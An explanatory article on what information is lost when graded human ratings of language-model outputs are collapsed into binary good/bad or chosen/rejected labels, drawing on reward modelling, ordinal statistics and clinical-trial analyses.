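# What is lost when graded human judgments of model outputs are collapsed into good and bad labels

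## What is a graded judgment, and where does it get cut in two?

Developers of language models pay people to judge what the models write, and use the judgments to train and test later versions. Much of this feedback consists of graded judgments, which are human ratings with more than two ordered levels, given to one output or to the difference between two outputs. A rater might score an answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, or call one answer "slightly better" than another. Many training methods accept only two labels, such as good and bad or chosen and rejected, so someone has to reduce the grades to two labels before training. Statisticians call this dichotomization, which means replacing a graded or continuous value with one of two labels, depending on whether it is above or below a cut-off.

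*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes the guidelines used to rate a large set of answers, with worked examples. One prompt contains a short paragraph about a pop song and a yes-or-no question about whether the paragraph includes any religious comments. The response "No" earns 4 out of 4 for helpfulness. The response "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" earns 3, presumably because one word would have been enough, but it still gets full marks for correctness.

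Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, used HelpSteer, the predecessor of these data, which has the same 0-to-4 scale. They needed desirable and undesirable examples, so they labeled scores of 3 and 4 positive and lower scores negative. Under that rule, the full-sentence answer and the higher-scoring one-word answer both become "good". Another response in the guidelines, which scored 1, tells someone asking about eczema that their body and soul may be tainted. It becomes "bad", as does every partially helpful answer that scored 2.

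*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected comparisons between pairs of responses to go with the ratings. Its guidelines include an example with two correct explanations of photosynthesis. One sets out the two stages in a numbered list and treats weak and strong light separately, and the other explains the process in three short paragraphs. The sample verdict rates the longer one "slightly better" for its style, formatting and some extra facts. Under the guidelines, that label applies only when the two responses don't differ in correctness or in following instructions. "Much better" applies when, for instance, one answer is right and the other wrong.

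The annotators' scale runs from −3 to 3, and the photosynthesis verdict is a −1. If three annotators all give that score, then in the simplest training set-up the team tried, the longer explanation enters the data as "chosen" and the shorter one as "rejected", with no record that the preference was slight. A pair whose rejected answer was false would enter in the same form.

### Ratings and preference strengths

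A rating applies to one output. A rating of a single named property is called an attribute rating, and HelpSteer2 has five of them: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A high rating doesn't always mean that the output is good. A 4 for verbosity means that the answer is long-winded, and the good answer "No" scored 0 for both verbosity and complexity. If an analyst cuts such a scale in two, the labels mean "a lot of the property" and "not much of it" rather than "good" and "bad".

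Preference strength is how much better one output in a pair is judged to be than the other, as stated by the annotator or inferred from other signals. It doesn't show whether either output is useful, so Wang, Bukharin and colleagues added a separate option, "Neither response is valid", for cases such as two answers that both get the time in Singapore wrong.

In the same data, the two kinds of grade mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. But among pairs whose two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is coarse, and a direct comparison can distinguish between two answers that both deserve a 3.

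### Four ways of collapsing a grade

The simplest method is to apply a cut-off to a rating, which engineers often call thresholding. Nguyen and colleagues took their cut-off from the scale. Psychologists have more often taken it from the sample, using the median split that Preacher and Rucker describe in *Dumbing it down* (2002), which labels everyone above the median score high and everyone below it low. A cut can preserve some of the grade. *KTO* (2024), which introduces a training method for two-way labels, suggests sorting scores into desirable and undesirable around a cut-off while giving extreme scores more weight.

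When annotators compare two responses, researchers usually record which one they preferred and discard how strongly they preferred it. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers had annotators pick one of two responses and mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. They then converted every judgment into a chosen and a rejected response, although they later restored some of the strength by adding a margin to the training formula. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), a practical reason for the conversion is that it produces training data that are easy to optimize.

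Analysts also delete ties and near-ties. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers recorded preference strength, but they left out comparisons at the weakest level and treated all the others as binary and of equal weight. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a stricter filter, which kept only the "much better" pairs from a five-point preference scale for testing models. A filter like that would remove the photosynthesis pair, so neither response would be labeled "chosen".

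Ties can appear even when no annotator can declare one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder at small differences. For each pair, they averaged the three most similar judgments and rounded the result. Judgments of −1, −1 and 1, for example, average about −0.33, which rounds to 0. About 22% of the samples rounded to 0, and the team excluded them from training as low-confidence preferences.

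A majority vote would instead have counted those three judgments as two to one for the first response and kept the pair. Replacing several annotators' judgments with the majority judgment is the fourth way of collapsing grades, and it discards their disagreement. It also needs a rule for ties. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines 10,461 comparisons, each judged on a five-point scale by two crowdworkers and two experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items, so the tie-breaking rule would determine the experts' "majority" judgment on about half of them.

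A label can drop the strength of each annotator's preference and still keep the split between annotators. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts any preference for A, clear or slight, as one vote for A, and a tie as half a vote for each side. Suppose four annotators answer "A clearly better", "A slightly better", "tie" and "B slightly better". A gets 2.5 votes out of 4, a soft label of 0.625. A majority vote would record only that A won, as if all four had clearly preferred A.

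### Asking a two-way question

When annotators answer a two-way question in the first place, there is no graded judgment to collapse, though the question may have collected less information than a graded one would have. For example, the HelpSteer2 guidelines have annotators grade five properties from 0 to 4 but mark safety only as pass or fail. Users also answer a two-way question when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which is the form most feedback takes in practice, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

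Reducing graded answers to two labels discards detail that somebody has already paid to collect. HelpSteer2, for example, used about 1,000 annotators, with an average of 3.41 on each sample. Anyone who has the grades can convert them to two labels at any time and try several cut-offs, but the grades can't be recovered from the labels alone. This is a reason to store the grades, whatever one decides to train on, though it doesn't show that they contain anything worth using.

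### Latent quality and the ordered logit

The usual model of grading assumes that each output has a latent quality, an unobserved continuous value that the grade measures coarsely. Thresholds divide the latent scale into intervals, one for each grade, so five grades need four thresholds. The rater perceives the quality with some random error and gives the grade for the interval that contains the perceived value.

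Write q for the latent quality and τₖ for the threshold at the upper end of grade k. If the error follows a logistic distribution, the chance that the perceived value falls below τₖ is

P(grade ≤ k) = σ(τₖ − q), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

This is the ordered logit, the main example of an ordinal model, which uses the order of the grades without assuming equal distances between them. The probability of grade k is the difference between two neighbouring cumulative probabilities: P(grade = k) = σ(τₖ − q) − σ(τₖ₋₁ − q).

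As an invented example, suppose the four thresholds separating grades 0 to 4 are −3, −1.5, 0 and 2, and an answer has quality 1. The probability of a grade of 2 or lower is σ(0 − 1), about 0.27, and the probability of 3 or lower is σ(2 − 1), about 0.73, so a grade of 3 has probability 0.46. A grade of 4 has probability 0.27, a grade of 2 has 0.19, and the two lowest grades share the remaining 0.08. The interval for grade 3 is wider than the interval for grade 2. With real data, the model estimates these widths from the ratings instead of assuming they are equal.

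With only two grades there is one threshold, τ, and the formula becomes P(good) = 1 − σ(τ − q) = σ(q − τ). If q is a weighted sum of measured features, this is ordinary logistic regression, with τ absorbed into the intercept. An analyst who merges several grades into two labels also keeps only one threshold. In the example, labelling 3 and 4 "good" keeps the threshold at 0, so P(good) = σ(1 − 0), or 0.73, and the formula no longer includes the thresholds at −3, −1.5 and 2.

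Thresholds and cut-offs are easy to confuse. The model estimates the four thresholds as positions on an unobserved scale, while the analyst chooses the cut-off, usually just one, on the scale the raters used.

The latent-quality model is a fairly strong assumption, because a single number has to represent accuracy, format, length and whatever else the rater cared about. The ordered logit also assumes that a change in quality shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every threshold, which may not be true of real raters.

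### The methods that take two labels

The same reasoning extends to pairs. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, put the difference between two rewards in the place of q, and let the grades run from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Reduce these grades to two, with a threshold at zero, and the result is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one output is a logistic function of the difference between two rewards:

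P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Under a Bradley–Terry model, answer A has a 62% chance of beating answer B if its reward is 0.5 higher, and a 95% chance if its reward is 3 higher. The prediction depends only on this gap, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. The rewards can therefore rank answers to the same prompt, but they don't set a threshold above which an answer is good.

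A reward model is trained on human judgments to give an output a numerical score. Developers typically take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and train it to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the model's score for a response. This loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, but it doesn't include how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. In principle the model can still learn gaps of different sizes, because annotators split more evenly between two close answers than between a good one and a bad one. The reward model then scores new outputs, and the developers adjust the language model to produce outputs that score well.

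Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward model's score r with a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under a fixed reference copy. The rest of the formula is the Bradley–Terry loss, so a standard DPO example also doesn't record how strongly the chosen answer was preferred.

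*KTO* works with separate outputs, each marked desirable or undesirable. Most of the public data available for its experiments came as pairs, so the researchers marked every chosen answer desirable and every rejected one undesirable, which they call a naive assumption. That conversion would mark the shorter photosynthesis explanation undesirable, even though it is correct and was only slightly less liked.

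Steering changes a model's output without changing its weights. A steering vector is a direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. Adding it during generation increases or reduces a property of the output. An activation a becomes a + αθ, where θ is the vector and α sets the strength. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), most methods learn the vector from pairs of samples, a positive one that shows the property and a negative one that shows its absence or opposite, such as a happy sentence and an unhappy one. A common method subtracts the average activation over the negative samples from the average over the positive ones.

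Answers are rated on a scale, so dividing them into two opposing sets requires a cut-off. For each attribute, Nguyen and colleagues drew 500 answers from above their cut-off and 500 from below it, so answers that scored 3 and answers that scored 4 went into the same positive set.

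## How much information does the cut throw away?

Grouping answers that scored 3 with answers that scored 4 erases a distinction that annotators made, though that distinction may have carried little information. *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) calculates the loss for a simple case, in which a researcher measures two things on continuous scales and splits one of them into two categories before checking how closely they are related.

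### Cutting a normal variable

Suppose the two variables, X and Y, follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, and X is measured in standard deviations from its mean. The researcher picks a cut-off c and replaces X with a label D, which is 1 above c and 0 below it. A share p of the observations lies above the cut-off and a share q below it. The height of the normal curve at c is h.

Because X has a mean of zero, its covariance with D is just the average of X times D. That average is the integral of xφ(x) from c upwards, where φ is the normal curve, and it comes to h. X has a standard deviation of 1 and D has one of √(pq), so the correlation between them is h/√(pq). Y is a multiple of X plus noise that has nothing to do with X, so the two correlations multiply:

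correlation of D with Y = r × h/√(pq).

At the median, h is 0.399 and √(pq) is 0.5, so the factor is 0.798. The square of a correlation is the share of Y's variance that X explains. Since 0.798 squared is 0.637, a cut at the median keeps about 64% of the explained variance. Cuts elsewhere keep less. Cohen gives 58% for a cut half a standard deviation from the mean, 44% at one standard deviation and 27% at one and a half.

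The factor depends only on where the cut falls, so a bigger sample doesn't shrink the proportion lost. It also applies to noisy scores. Cohen warned against confusing this loss with ordinary measurement error, which lowers r before the cut lowers it further.

MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, simulated 50 observations from a population in which two variables had a correlation of 0.40. The sample correlation was 0.30, with a p-value of 0.03, which most researchers would report as evidence of a relationship. They then split one variable at its median into two groups of 25. The correlation fell to 0.21 and the p-value rose to 0.15, so the data no longer supported that conclusion.

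A single sample can mislead by chance, so a more useful measure is statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size when it exists. With a population correlation of 0.40, 50 observations and the usual 5% significance level, the power is 0.84. The median split reduces the correlation to 0.32 and the power to 0.63. An analysis without the cut would have reached 0.63 with 32 observations, so cutting X was equivalent to discarding 36% of the sample.

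Cohen also calculated how many extra cases a researcher needs to make up for the cut. Detecting a correlation of 0.30 with 80% power takes 84 cases if X is left uncut and 133 if X is cut at the median, an increase of 58%. For a cut one standard deviation from the mean, the increase is about 130%.

The loss grows if the researcher cuts Y as well. Someone might do this when checking an automatic judge against people, by reducing both sets of scores to good and bad before comparing them. With both cuts at the median, the correlation between the two labels is

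2 · arcsin(r) / π.

The formula comes from counting agreements. Two median-split normal variables fall on the same side of their cut-offs with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, and the correlation between the labels is the probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree. For r = 0.40 the labels agree 63% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.26 and a power of 0.45. In the sample that MacCallum and colleagues drew, 26 pairs of labels agreed and 24 disagreed, which makes a correlation of 0.04, although the paper prints 0.06. (Cohen had simply applied the factor 0.798 twice, which they point out is a mistake. It hardly matters at r = 0.40, but at r = 0.90 it gives 0.57 instead of 0.71.)

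In small samples, a cut often raises the correlation, and researchers sometimes cite that increase to defend the cut. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples for each combination of sample size and true correlation they tested. With 50 observations, the median split raised the sample correlation in 24% of samples when the true correlation was 0.30, and in 41% when it was 0.10.

This happens because chance affects the two sample correlations differently, since one uses the exact position of every observation and the other uses only its side of the median. With 50 observations, the difference between them has a standard deviation of roughly 0.09. The expected drop at r = 0.30 is only 0.06, so chance often outweighs it. With 300 observations, the cut raised the correlation in just 4% of samples. A higher correlation after the cut is therefore not evidence that cutting was a good idea.

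All of these figures assume normality. Cohen thought that the multiplying factors might be 1% to 15% higher in real data, which still leaves a substantial loss. More importantly for ratings, the figures compare two labels with a continuous scale, and a 0-to-4 rating is already coarse. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) says that the loss from using four or five groups can be quite small. This is consistent with the normal calculation, in which five groups of equal size, each scored at its average, keep about 90% of the explained variance. An analyst who goes from five grades to two therefore incurs most, but not all, of the loss that the classical result describes.

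### Comparing two models on a five-point scale

A developer with graded ratings often wants to know whether a new model's answers are better than the old one's. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they compare a treatment with a placebo on an ordered scale of recovery. In 1993 John Whitehead published a formula for how many patients such a trial needs. White, Marley-Zagar and colleagues (2023), in *artcat*, which introduces software for planning trials, give it in full. With two groups of equal size, the total number of observations is

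n = 12 (z₁ + z₂)² / (d² (1 − Σp³)).

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, and d is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio between the groups. Each p is one grade's share of the judgments, averaged over both groups. The formula assumes an ordered logit model, in which the odds ratio is the same wherever one divides the scale.

The number of grades affects the required sample size only through Σp³, the sum of the cubes of each grade's share of the ratings. Σp³ is the probability that three ratings picked at random all have the same grade. It is close to 0 when the scale is very fine. When most ratings fall in one grade, it is close to 1 and the required sample becomes very large.

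Suppose people rate two models' answers from 0 to 4, and the five grades make up 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25% of the ratings across both models. With an odds ratio of 1.5, the better model earns a 4 on about 29% of its answers, against 21% for the other, and a 3 or 4 on about 70%, against 60%. The cubed shares add up to 0.089, so 1 − Σp³ is 0.911 and, by the formula, the comparison needs 629 ratings, or 315 per model.

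An analyst who cuts the scale first needs more:

| How the ratings are used | 1 − Σp³ | Ratings needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| All five grades | 0.91 | 315 |
| 3 and 4 count as good | 0.68 | 420 |
| Only 4 counts as good | 0.56 | 510 |
| 2, 3 and 4 count as good | 0.38 | 749 |
| Everything except 0 counts as good | 0.14 | 2,011 |

The most efficient cut requires a third more ratings, and the last one requires more than six times as many. Since the two shares, p and q, add up to 1, 1 − p³ − q³ simplifies to 3pq, which reaches its maximum of 0.75 when the labels split evenly. No cut-off on this scale gives an even split. The nearest counts 3 and 4 as good, and Nguyen and colleagues used it to build their steering data.

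By the same formula, merging only grades 0 and 1 raises the requirement from 315 to 316, while merging only 3 and 4 raises it to 400. Nearly all of the loss from the least damaging cut therefore comes from merging 3 and 4, because most answers get one of those two grades.

White and colleagues found the same pattern when they split grades instead of merging them. In their example, a trial in which 40% of the control group and 20% of the treated group had a bad outcome needed 216 patients for 90% power. Splitting off a worst outcome that occurred in only 1% of the control group did not change that number. Splitting the good outcomes, which made up 60% of the control group, in half reduced it to 154.

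Their paper warns that the extra power comes from distinctions among common outcomes, which may not be the ones that matter. The same applies to ratings. A new model could get 4s on many outputs where the old one got 3s, yet get no fewer 0s. An ordinal analysis would correctly find the new model better, but a hurried reader might wrongly conclude that it makes fewer serious mistakes. The single odds ratio describes both the change in 4s and the change in 0s only if the model's advantage is the same at every threshold.

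Whitehead's formula is an approximation, and White and colleagues show that it slightly underestimates the sample size needed when the effect is large. The error is negligible for odds ratios near 1.5. A more practical limit is that the formula assumes ratings are independent, so three annotators' scores for one answer don't count as three ratings.

### The information in one comparison

Preference data come in pairs, and how much information a cut loses depends on the pair. The loss can be measured with Fisher information, which describes how precisely an unknown quantity can be estimated from one observation. With n independent observations, the variance of a good estimate is about 1/(n × information), so an observation with twice the information is as useful as two of the others.

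Let s be the gap between the rewards of two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model an annotator picks the first answer with probability σ(s) and the second with probability σ(−s). Differentiating the logarithm of these probabilities with respect to s gives σ(−s) when the annotator picks the first and −σ(s) when the annotator picks the second. Fisher information is the variance of that derivative, which comes to

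σ(s)σ(−s).

When the gap s is 0, the annotator is equally likely to pick either answer, and the information is at its maximum of 1/4. At s = 3, the annotator picks the better answer 95% of the time and the information is 0.045. At s = 4, the annotator would pick it 98% of the time, so a single choice does little to distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 4.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the same product to decide which pairs to send to annotators. They compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. They recommend comparing responses whose rewards differ moderately and whose features vary widely.

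Now suppose that annotators could report how much better the first answer seemed on a scale with no limits and no rounding. The report is s plus logistic noise, the same noise that produces the Bradley–Terry choice. Fisher information is the variance of the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to s. With logistic noise, that derivative is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Willett and Swaszek (1997) proved in *A fact about the logistic distribution* that no other distribution has this property. The variance is 1/3, so the report carries information of 1/3 whatever the size of the gap.

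A graded answer can carry at most (1/3)/(σ(s)σ(−s)) times as much information as a plain choice, where s is the gap between the two answers. This ratio is 1.33 for two equally good answers, 1.7 at a gap of 1, 3.2 at a gap of 2 and about 7.4 at a gap of 3. Most of the loss therefore falls on clear comparisons, where nearly everyone would give the same label. Because that label is predictable, recording it teaches a model very little about the size of the gap.

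Real scales have a limited number of grades. With logistic noise, any such scale carries information of (1 − Σp³)/3, where the p's are now the probabilities of the grades for that particular pair. The same expression appears in Whitehead's formula, and with two grades it reduces to σ(s)σ(−s). Suppose a scale has four grades, "clearly better" and "slightly better" in each direction, with thresholds at −2, 0 and 2. It carries 1.2 times the information of a plain choice when the two answers are equally good, and 4.4 times as much when the gap between them is 3. One additional grade on each side therefore recovers a good part of the information an unlimited scale would give.

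On this account, the photosynthesis pair loses little by becoming "chosen" and "rejected", but a pair with one right answer and one wrong answer could lose most of its information about the gap. Clear pairs are also more worth annotating on a graded scale than Shen and colleagues' analogy suggests, up to the point where every annotator gives the top grade and the scale can't record a larger gap.

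These ratios measure information about the size of the gap. Someone who only needs to know which answer is better already learns that from a single choice 95% of the time at s = 3. The size matters when a reward model has to learn from many pairs at once how much each property of an answer is worth.

The result from Afsharrad and colleagues also depends heavily on the assumption that the grade reflects the same latent value as the choice. They build this into their model by placing thresholds on the reward difference itself. If "much better" instead reflects how confident the annotator felt, or how that person likes to use the word "much", the extra information may be about the annotator. Whether real strength labels are too noisy to be worth keeping is an empirical question that a formula for Fisher information can't settle.

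Grades also can't make up for inattention. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, assumes that annotators perceive only a fraction β of the gap they would see if they thought the comparison through. The information a choice gives about the full gap is then β² times the product of the two choice probabilities, so halving an annotator's attention cuts the maximum information to a quarter. When choices split close to 50–50, the two answers may be equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that hardly any annotators noticed.

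In the second case a grade helps only a little, because an annotator who has missed an error can't say how much it matters. If the full gap is 3 and β is 0.1, the annotator responds as if the gap were 0.3. For a gap that small, even an unlimited scale gives only about 1.4 times as much information as a choice.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) reaches the same broad conclusion through a different theoretical argument. It proves that ordinal feedback lowers a reward model's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise, under a condition that the usual loss function meets. In its experiments with binary, three-level and five-level feedback, finer grades gave more accurate reward models.

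### What happens with real data

The best tests of the theory outside AI come from medicine, where researchers have large trials with ordered outcomes. *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials* (Selman, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that Armstrong and Sloan found the variance of an odds ratio to be 25% to 50% higher with binary logistic regression than with an ordinal model. An analyst would need 25% to 50% more data to compensate, a range that includes the 33% from the five-point example.

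Altman and Royston describe a case in which analysts cut a predictor. In a model of prognosis for patients with a liver disease, bilirubin, a blood measurement, explained 31% more of the variability in the data when the analysts kept it continuous than when they split it at the median.

Ceyisakar, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021), in *Ordinal outcome analysis improves the detection of between-hospital differences in outcome*, studied a task similar to ranking many models. They sampled real patients from a collection of head-injury studies and a stroke trial, and assigned them to 250 fictitious hospitals. Each hospital improved or worsened its patients' chances by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.35 on the log-odds scale. They then simulated the patients' outcomes and counted how many hospitals each analysis flagged as different from the average. They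 repeated this 500 times, with between 25 and 200 patients per hospital.

In the stroke data, an ordinal analysis needed 73 patients per hospital to flag as many hospitals as a favorable-or-unfavorable cut did with 134, or a cut between death or severe disability and everything else did with 200. When the team made all the hospitals identical, every method flagged fewer than 1% of them, so the ordinal analysis's greater sensitivity didn't come from false alarms.

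The overall figures for the favorable-or-unfavorable cut are less dependable. The paper reports that the ordinal analysis could reduce the number of patients needed by up to 32% in one dataset and 13% in the other, but the two figures are swapped between the abstract and the results section. The example of 73 against 134 patients is a 46% reduction, which is larger than either figure. The reductions relative to the mortality cut, 37% for head injury and 63% for stroke, are consistent throughout the paper.

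The CRASH trial tested whether corticosteroids help people with head injuries by giving 10,008 patients either the drug or a placebo. The investigators stopped enrollment in 2004 because more patients were dying on the drug, 21.1% within two weeks against 17.9% on placebo. In *The added value of ordinal analysis in clinical trials*, Roozenbeek, Lingsma and colleagues (2011) reanalyzed data from the 9,554 patients whose condition at six months was known. Since the trial had already shown that the drug did harm, they could check which analyses of the six-month outcomes would have detected it.

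The outcome scale has five grades: death, vegetative state, severe disability, moderate disability and good recovery. Trials usually cut it between severe and moderate disability. With that cut, the odds of a bad outcome were 1.09 times as high on the drug (p = 0.096), so a conventional analysis would have found no significant effect. An ordinal model that merged vegetative state with severe disability but kept the other grades separate gave an odds ratio of 1.15 (p = 0.0007).

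They also tried a "sliding dichotomy", which keeps two labels but sets the cut-off according to each patient's prognosis. Patients with the best prognosis counted as doing well only if they recovered fully, while those with the worst prognosis only had to survive. This gave an odds ratio of 1.19 and a p-value of 0.0002.

Roozenbeek and colleagues describe the improvement as a 2- to 2.5-fold gain in "information density". They compare test statistics (the estimated effect divided by its standard error), which were 1.66 for the usual cut, 3.41 for the ordinal model and 3.69 for the sliding dichotomy. The ordinal model's statistic is 2.05 times that of the usual cut, as they report. The sliding dichotomy's is 2.22 times as large, although they report 2.56.

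Neither ratio measures information in Fisher's sense, because a test statistic also rises when the estimated effect is larger. The published confidence intervals can be used to roughly separate information from effect size. They imply that the variance of the estimate was about 60% higher with the usual cut than with the ordinal model. Whitehead's formula, applied to the overall shares of the outcomes, predicts only 26%. But the analyses adjusted for each patient's prognosis, and applying the formula separately to patients with good, middling and poor prognoses raises the prediction to 54%, close to the 60% implied by the intervals.

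As with the clear comparisons, the binary label provided little information about the drug in the group with the best prognosis, because 91% of those patients ended up on the favorable side of the usual cut whichever treatment they received. Full recovery was much less certain, at 75%, and the ordinal model could use that variation.

The rest of the twofold gain came from a larger estimated effect, which has more to do with this drug than with ordinal models. The drug's harm was mostly to survival. When Roozenbeek and colleagues cut the scale between death and everything else, the odds ratio was 1.27 and the test statistic was 4.16, higher than for the ordinal model. The ordinal model assumes one odds ratio for the whole scale, and that assumption failed a formal test, as these results suggest it would. In an earlier simulation of a treatment that affected only mortality, members of the same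 team were surprised to find that ordinal analysis still had more power than a cut at death. In the real trial, the cut at death gave the stronger result, but the cut that most head-injury trials use would have missed the harm altogether.

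## How does the choice of cut-off change the result?

In the CRASH data, moving the cut-off changed how clearly the drug's harm showed up. In other data it can change which side wins. Suppose people rate 100 answers from each of two models on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Model B | 5 | 10 | 20 | 45 | 20 |

If 4 and 5 count as good, B wins by 65 to 60. If only 5 counts, A wins by 40 to 20. If everything except the worst grade counts, B wins by 95 to 80.

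The gap between 65 and 60 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.47 in a standard two-proportion test). The other two gaps are hard to dismiss as chance, with p-values of about 0.002 in A's favor and 0.001 in B's. Two analysts who chose different cut-offs could therefore reach opposite, statistically significant conclusions from the same 200 ratings.

Each cut-off measures something different. The number of 5s shows how often a model is excellent, which matters to someone who generates several answers and keeps the best. The number of 1s shows how often it fails badly, which matters more if nobody checks the output. Counting 4s and 5s shows how often an answer is good enough, provided that 4 is the lowest acceptable rating for the task.

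Moving the cut-off can change which model wins when one model has more ratings at both ends of the scale than the other. When one model is ahead at every cut-off, moving the cut-off changes only the size of its lead.

Using all five grades doesn't settle which model is better here. B has the higher average, 3.65 against 3.5. But if one rating is drawn at random from each model, A's is higher 41% of the time and B's 38%, and the rest are ties. *Role of the Proportional Odds Assumption for the Analysis of Ordinal Outcomes* (Long, Wiegers and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to report the full distribution of grades in such cases, because any single number oversimplifies it.

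### A stroke drug with benefits and harms

Their example of an effect in both directions is a trial of alteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. They report that patients on the drug had more good outcomes and also more poor ones. *Thrombolysis with Alteplase 3 to 4.5 Hours after Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Hacke, Kaste and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial, which gave 821 patients either alteplase or a placebo and scored their condition after 90 days on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

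The investigators had decided in advance to count scores of 0 and 1 as favorable. By that definition, 52.4% of the alteplase group had a favorable outcome, against 45.2% on placebo (p = 0.04). When they also counted a score of 2, slight disability, as favorable, the p-value rose to 0.11. If the cut-off is between 4 and 5, so that only patients who were bedridden or dead count as bad outcomes, the drug looks slightly harmful, with 14.8% bad outcomes against 13.4% on placebo. If only death counts as bad, the drug looks slightly helpful again, at 6.7% against 8.2%.

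The apparent harm at the third cut-off is about six extra patients, which could easily be due to chance. In *Effects of Alteplase for Acute Stroke on the Distribution of Functional Outcomes*, Lees, Emberson and colleagues pooled nine trials with 6,756 patients and tried every cut-off. The odds ratio for a good outcome with the drug was 1.40 when only a complete absence of symptoms counted as good. It fell as the definition loosened, reaching 0.93 (confidence interval 0.82 to 1.06) when survival was enough. They concluded that the benefit shrinks, but found no evidence that it turns into harm. Alteplase did raise the risk of fatal bleeding in the brain in the first week by about 2 percentage points, which mostly doesn't show up in the scores months later.

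In the alteplase data, then, the cut-off mainly affects how large the benefit looks and whether there seems to be one, rather than truly reversing the result. Long and colleagues also discuss RESCUEicp, a trial of removing part of the skull to relieve pressure after a head injury. Its results are closer to the two-model example. The operation had a significant net benefit across the scale, but there were signs that it left more patients in a vegetative state or severely disabled and that fewer made a good recovery. Surgery therefore looks better than usual care if the cut-off separates death from survival, but worse if it separates good recovery from every other outcome.

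### Answers close to the cut-off

Altman and Royston point out that a cut-off treats two people just either side of it as very different when they are very similar. If ratings of 4 and 5 count as good, outputs rated 3 and 4 get opposite labels, while outputs rated 1 and 3 are both labeled bad.

This makes the result sensitive to how strict the raters are. In the two-model example, 65 of B's ratings are 3s or 4s, on either side of the cut-off, compared with 30 of A's. If a stricter group of raters gave a 3 to one in five of the answers that now have a 4, B's score would drop from 65 to 56 and A's from 60 to 56, so B's lead would disappear. B's lead in average rating would only narrow, from 0.15 to 0.10.

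Random disagreement between raters also affects labels most near the cut-off. Under the latent-quality model, half of all raters label an answer exactly at the cut-off "good", so two raters give it different labels half the time. For an answer 3 units above the cut-off, they differ only 9% of the time.

### Choosing the cut-off that gives the best result

An analyst who has no natural cut-off may try several and report the one that gives the clearest result. Cancer researchers have often done this with tumor markers, which are measurements that may help predict how a disease will develop. They call the chosen value the "optimal" cutpoint. In *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, Altman (1998) prefers to call the procedure the "minimum P-value method".

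Altman, citing work he published with three colleagues in 1994, puts the false-positive rate of this method at around 40%, when it should be 5%. A p-value of 0.002 found this way is about equivalent to a p-value of 0.05 from a cut-off chosen in advance. *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) gives a false-positive rate of 25% to 50%.

Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher demonstrated the problem in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, using data from 109 breast cancer patients. The marker was the S-phase fraction, the percentage of tumor cells that are copying their DNA. They randomly shuffled the marker values among the patients, which destroyed any real connection with survival, and then looked for the best cut-off. They found a "significant" effect in 44 of 100 shuffles.

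A correction is possible if the analyst admits to the search. Let z be the normal score that corresponds to the smallest p-value, φ(z) the height of the normal curve there, and ε the share of observations at each end of the scale that the search left out. The corrected p-value is approximately

φ(z) · (z − 1/z) · ln((1 − ε)²/ε²) + 4φ(z)/z.

In the unshuffled data, the best cut-off had a p-value of 0.007, which corresponds to a z of about 2.70. The search left out 10% at each end. With these values, the formula gives a corrected p-value of 0.12, so the result was no longer significant. In the shuffled data, the correction reduced the number of false positives from 44 to 5.

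Searching for the best cut-off also exaggerates the size of an effect. Royston and colleagues looked for the best age cut-off in a trial of patients with liver disease. It was 45 when they considered age alone and 65 when they adjusted for other factors. With the cut-off at 65, older patients appeared to die at 4.2 times the rate of younger ones. When the team instead chose the cut-off on a random half of the patients and applied it to the other half, the median estimate over 50 such splits was 1.8.

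Researchers still search for the best cut-off, despite continued warnings. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, a study of a gene in brain tumors, shows what this search can produce in three groups of patients. In one group, the best cut-off gave p = 0.0041, which became 0.094 after correction. In another, the best cut-off made high activity of the gene look protective, the opposite of the result in the other two groups.

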